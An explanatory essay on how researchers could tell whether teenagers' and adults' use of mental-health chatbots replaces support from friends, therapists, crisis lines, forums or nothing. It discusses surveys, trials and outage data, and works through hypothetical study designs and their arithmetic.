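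Teenagers who get mental health support often use more than one source. In a survey of nearly 24,000 English adolescents that the University of Oxford (2024) describes, 27 percent had received some support for their mental health in the past year, and more than half of those had received at least two kinds. Twenty-three percent had support from parents, carers or friends, and around nine in ten of them found it helpful. If a chatbot replaced some of these conversations, it would be replacing support that teenagers usually find helpful.

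A trial can deal with differences between users and non-users by assigning people at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They also measured how much participants socialised with real people, on a scale from 0 to 5.

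By the end of the trial, participants socialised slightly less and were slightly less lonely. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. Ruling this out would require a comparison group without a chatbot, but everyone in the trial had one.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day socialised less by the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had socialised at the start. ChatGPT may have replaced time with other people, but participants chose how long to chat, so the link could have another explanation. For example, someone whose friends were away that month would have had more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see.

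The random assignment is better for comparing one kind of chatbot conversation with another. People who talked about personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the participants talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day because a study had asked them to. A person who opens it in tears after a break-up may be giving up a different sort of human contact.

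### Crisis lines

Most users probably wouldn't have turned to a crisis line instead. Few Americans contact 988 in a given year, and even among the 53 people who described using a chatbot in a crisis, more than half had never tried a helpline.

A small share of chatbot users could still matter a great deal to 988. Five percent of the roughly 27 million American adults who use chatbots for support would be 1.35 million people, a quarter of the number who contacted 988 in 2024. Chatbots probably haven't suddenly drawn away that many people, since demand for 988 rose by 15 percent in the year to March 2026. They may well have drawn away a smaller number, because demand might have risen more without them, perhaps by 20 percent. The 988 total also includes people who called because ChatGPT gave them the number.

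Researchers can also ask people what they would do. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety about their intentions to seek help from chatbots, friends and family, professionals, and anonymous sources online. Researchers can use such answers to rank the options, but people usually give them when calm, and someone who ranks her best friend first may still open ChatGPT at 3 a.m. because the friend is asleep.

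*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* uses a randomised experiment to test whether a warning changes people's intentions. Participants responded to written scenarios, so the experiment can show that a warning makes people more willing to consider a professional, but not that any of them made an appointment.

### Web searches and forums

Some chatbot conversations replace a web search. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long a panic attack lasts would probably have typed the same question into Google a few years ago, so no human contact is lost. Respondents in Ueda and colleagues' survey were still less likely to name AI than search engines or social media among their usual sources of help.

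Among teenagers the order may be different. NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports a survey of people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence. For mental health advice and support, a quarter had used chatbots, 22 percent mental health websites, 18 percent forums and chat groups, and 15 percent mental health apps. The figures overlap because a teenager could use more than one of these. To find out whether chatbots took users from websites and forums, we would need the same figures from before ChatGPT existed.

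NTD also reports that teenagers who were not receiving professional help in person disproportionately used online resources. This fits the claim about a gap in care better than the American surveys do. But the finding covers online resources in general, and a teenager who reads a charity's website because she can't get counselling might never use a chatbot.

Online forums are harder to classify. A stranger who replies "this happened to me too" offers a little human contact, so a chatbot used in place of a forum is a substitute in the sense used here. A survey that covers only therapists and friends would not record this loss of contact.

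Outages show some of what people do when they lose access to a chatbot. The AI Security Institute studied a Reddit forum about Character.AI that has about 2.5 million users. During an outage on 10 June, posts rose from the usual 33 or so an hour to about a thousand. Negative posts increased sharply during outages. Many users described what they saw as withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness, or said that they had lost sleep or neglected their responsibilities. Some asked other users for support.

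Those requests suggest that some people turn to other humans when the chatbot is gone. But a thousand posts is only one for every 2,500 forum users. The other users may have phoned a friend, gone to bed or not noticed the outage. When any popular service fails, people also go to its forum to ask whether it is down for others.

The institute counted posts, not calls or visits, so its figures can't show whether anyone talked to a friend or a crisis line instead. The figures also concern companion characters. Someone who has lost access to a particular character may feel bereaved, whereas a ChatGPT user can open Gemini and carry on. AIBM (2025), a US research organisation focused on boys and men, likewise mentions withdrawal-like symptoms when companion services shut down, and suggests the risk is greatest among heavy users, who are often isolated.

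### Nothing

No survey gives a good estimate of how many users would have had no other support. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, 13 percent said they usually turn to no one with mental health concerns, but respondents who chose "no one" could not also choose AI. The useful figure would be the number who named a chatbot and no human source.

A few Belgian students told Bernaerts and colleagues that they used chatbots because they saw no alternative. Nearly half of the students found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person. Some of them might otherwise have kept their worries to themselves, in which case the chatbot replaced nothing, even if they had plenty of friends and a free counsellor on campus.

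Even when a chatbot conversation replaces no human contact, its effect depends on what the person would have done otherwise. One person might have lain awake for three hours, another might have drunk alone, and a third might have fallen asleep in ten minutes. A conversation that keeps the third person up until 3 a.m. could leave them worse off.

A chatbot conversation at night may also replace one the person would have had the next day. Ruth may have nobody to talk to at 2 a.m., but if she would have phoned a friend at breakfast and now feels too much better to bother, the chatbot replaced that call. Researchers who asked only about the night would miss the call and might conclude that the chatbot replaced nothing, so they need to follow people for at least several days.

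### What a trial against a waiting list can show

Trials of therapy chatbots often compare people who get the chatbot with people waiting for it, and some have had encouraging results. Bernaerts and colleagues describe a trial of Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot trained on techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial found reductions in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders after four weeks. But a trial against a waiting list can't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, because nobody in it sees a therapist.

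Suppose everyone in such a trial starts with a PHQ-8 score of 14. After eight weeks, the people on the waiting list average 12, because some people improve without treatment, and the people with the chatbot average 9. The chatbot group then does 3 points better than the waiting-list group. If a third group had seen a therapist, it might have averaged 9 too, or it might have averaged 6.

Using a figure from a separate trial of therapy doesn't solve the problem, because its patients may have been more or less ill. Waiting for treatment also differs somewhat from having nothing. Someone who expects treatment in two months may put off looking for other help, which would make the chatbot seem more helpful than it would in ordinary life.

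To compare a chatbot with a therapist, researchers have to assign people at random to one or the other. They should also decide in advance how much worse the chatbot can be and still count as equivalent, say 2 points on the outcome scale. If the chatbot turned out to be 1 point worse, with a confidence interval from 1 point better to 3 points worse, the difference would not be statistically significant. But the trial would not have shown equivalence, because the chatbot could still be 3 points worse, which is over the 2-point limit.

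A waiting list is the more useful comparison for someone who really would have had nothing. The average benefit to all users depends on how many people are in that position:

average benefit = (share who would have had nothing × gain over nothing) − (share who gave up a therapist × loss compared with a therapist)

Suppose the chatbot is 3 points better than nothing and 3 points worse than a therapist. If 80 percent of users would have had nothing and 20 percent gave up a therapist, the average benefit is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3, or 1.8 points. If the split is even, the average benefit is zero. The waiting-list trial would have the same result in both cases.

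### Designs that could identify substitution

Researchers could learn what users would do without a chatbot by checking whether they contact other people more when it suddenly becomes unavailable. They could also check whether chatbot use falls when human care becomes easier to get and rises when it becomes harder to get, which would show whether a lack of care sends people to chatbots.

A ChatGPT outage would be a good test of whether people use the chatbot in place of a crisis line. In September 2025, the 988 crisis line received about 673,000 calls, texts and chats, or about 935 an hour. It would normally receive about 1,870 in a two-hour outage, and chance alone could easily move that number by 5 percent in either direction, so an extra 100 contacts would be just about noticeable. Combining several outages would reveal smaller effects. Researchers would have to compare each outage with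 the same hours in other weeks, because evenings are busy anyway. They would probably underestimate how many people use ChatGPT instead of a crisis line, since many users would switch to another chatbot or wait for ChatGPT to come back.

Researchers could run a longer test by paying a random half of a group of volunteers to stop writing to chatbots about their feelings for a month, and counting how often both halves called or messaged friends and saw professionals. This would supply the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. Including people at risk of suicide who depend on a chatbot would be unethical, so the test would leave out some of the most important users.

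States will start applying the new Medicaid work rules at different times, so comparing early and late states could show what happens when people lose care. Suppose the share of low-income adults who use chatbots for emotional support rises from 20 to 24.6 percent in early states and from 20 to 23 percent in late ones. The growing popularity of chatbots would account for 3 points of the rise in early states, and the work rules for the other 1.6. If one in ten of these adults lost Medicaid, losing it would have raised chatbot use within that group by 16 points, which is as large as the difference between insured and uninsured adults in KFF's poll.

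But reliably detecting a rise of 1.6 points would take about 20,000 people in each group of states, both before and after the change. No survey of chatbot use for support is nearly that large, so the researchers would probably need data from OpenAI or another chatbot company. They would also have to check that the early states were not already following a different trend before the change.

The opening of a new clinic allows a smaller test of the same kind. If people in a county with no therapist write to chatbots about their feelings less often after a clinic opens, they were probably doing so partly because they had no therapist. But clinics tend to open where demand is growing, which could hide the drop. A fairer comparison would be with counties that have approved a clinic but not yet opened it.

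Offering free therapy at random avoids this problem, but not everyone will accept. Suppose that 40 percent of chatbot users who get the offer have therapy over the next three months, compared with 10 percent of the others. Those with the offer average 8.5 emotional chatbot conversations a month, and the others average 10. The offer therefore led 30 in every 100 people to have therapy and lowered the average by 1.5 conversations. If it affected chatbot use only by getting people into therapy, the estimated effect of therapy on those people is 1.5 ÷ 0.30, or five fewer conversations a month.

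Recording the time of each conversation would also be useful. If people with therapy wrote to chatbots half as often as people without it in the evening, but just as often after midnight, a weekly appointment could replace some of this use but not conversations like Ruth's. Testing whether a person could replace those would require offering another random group someone to call at 2 a.m.
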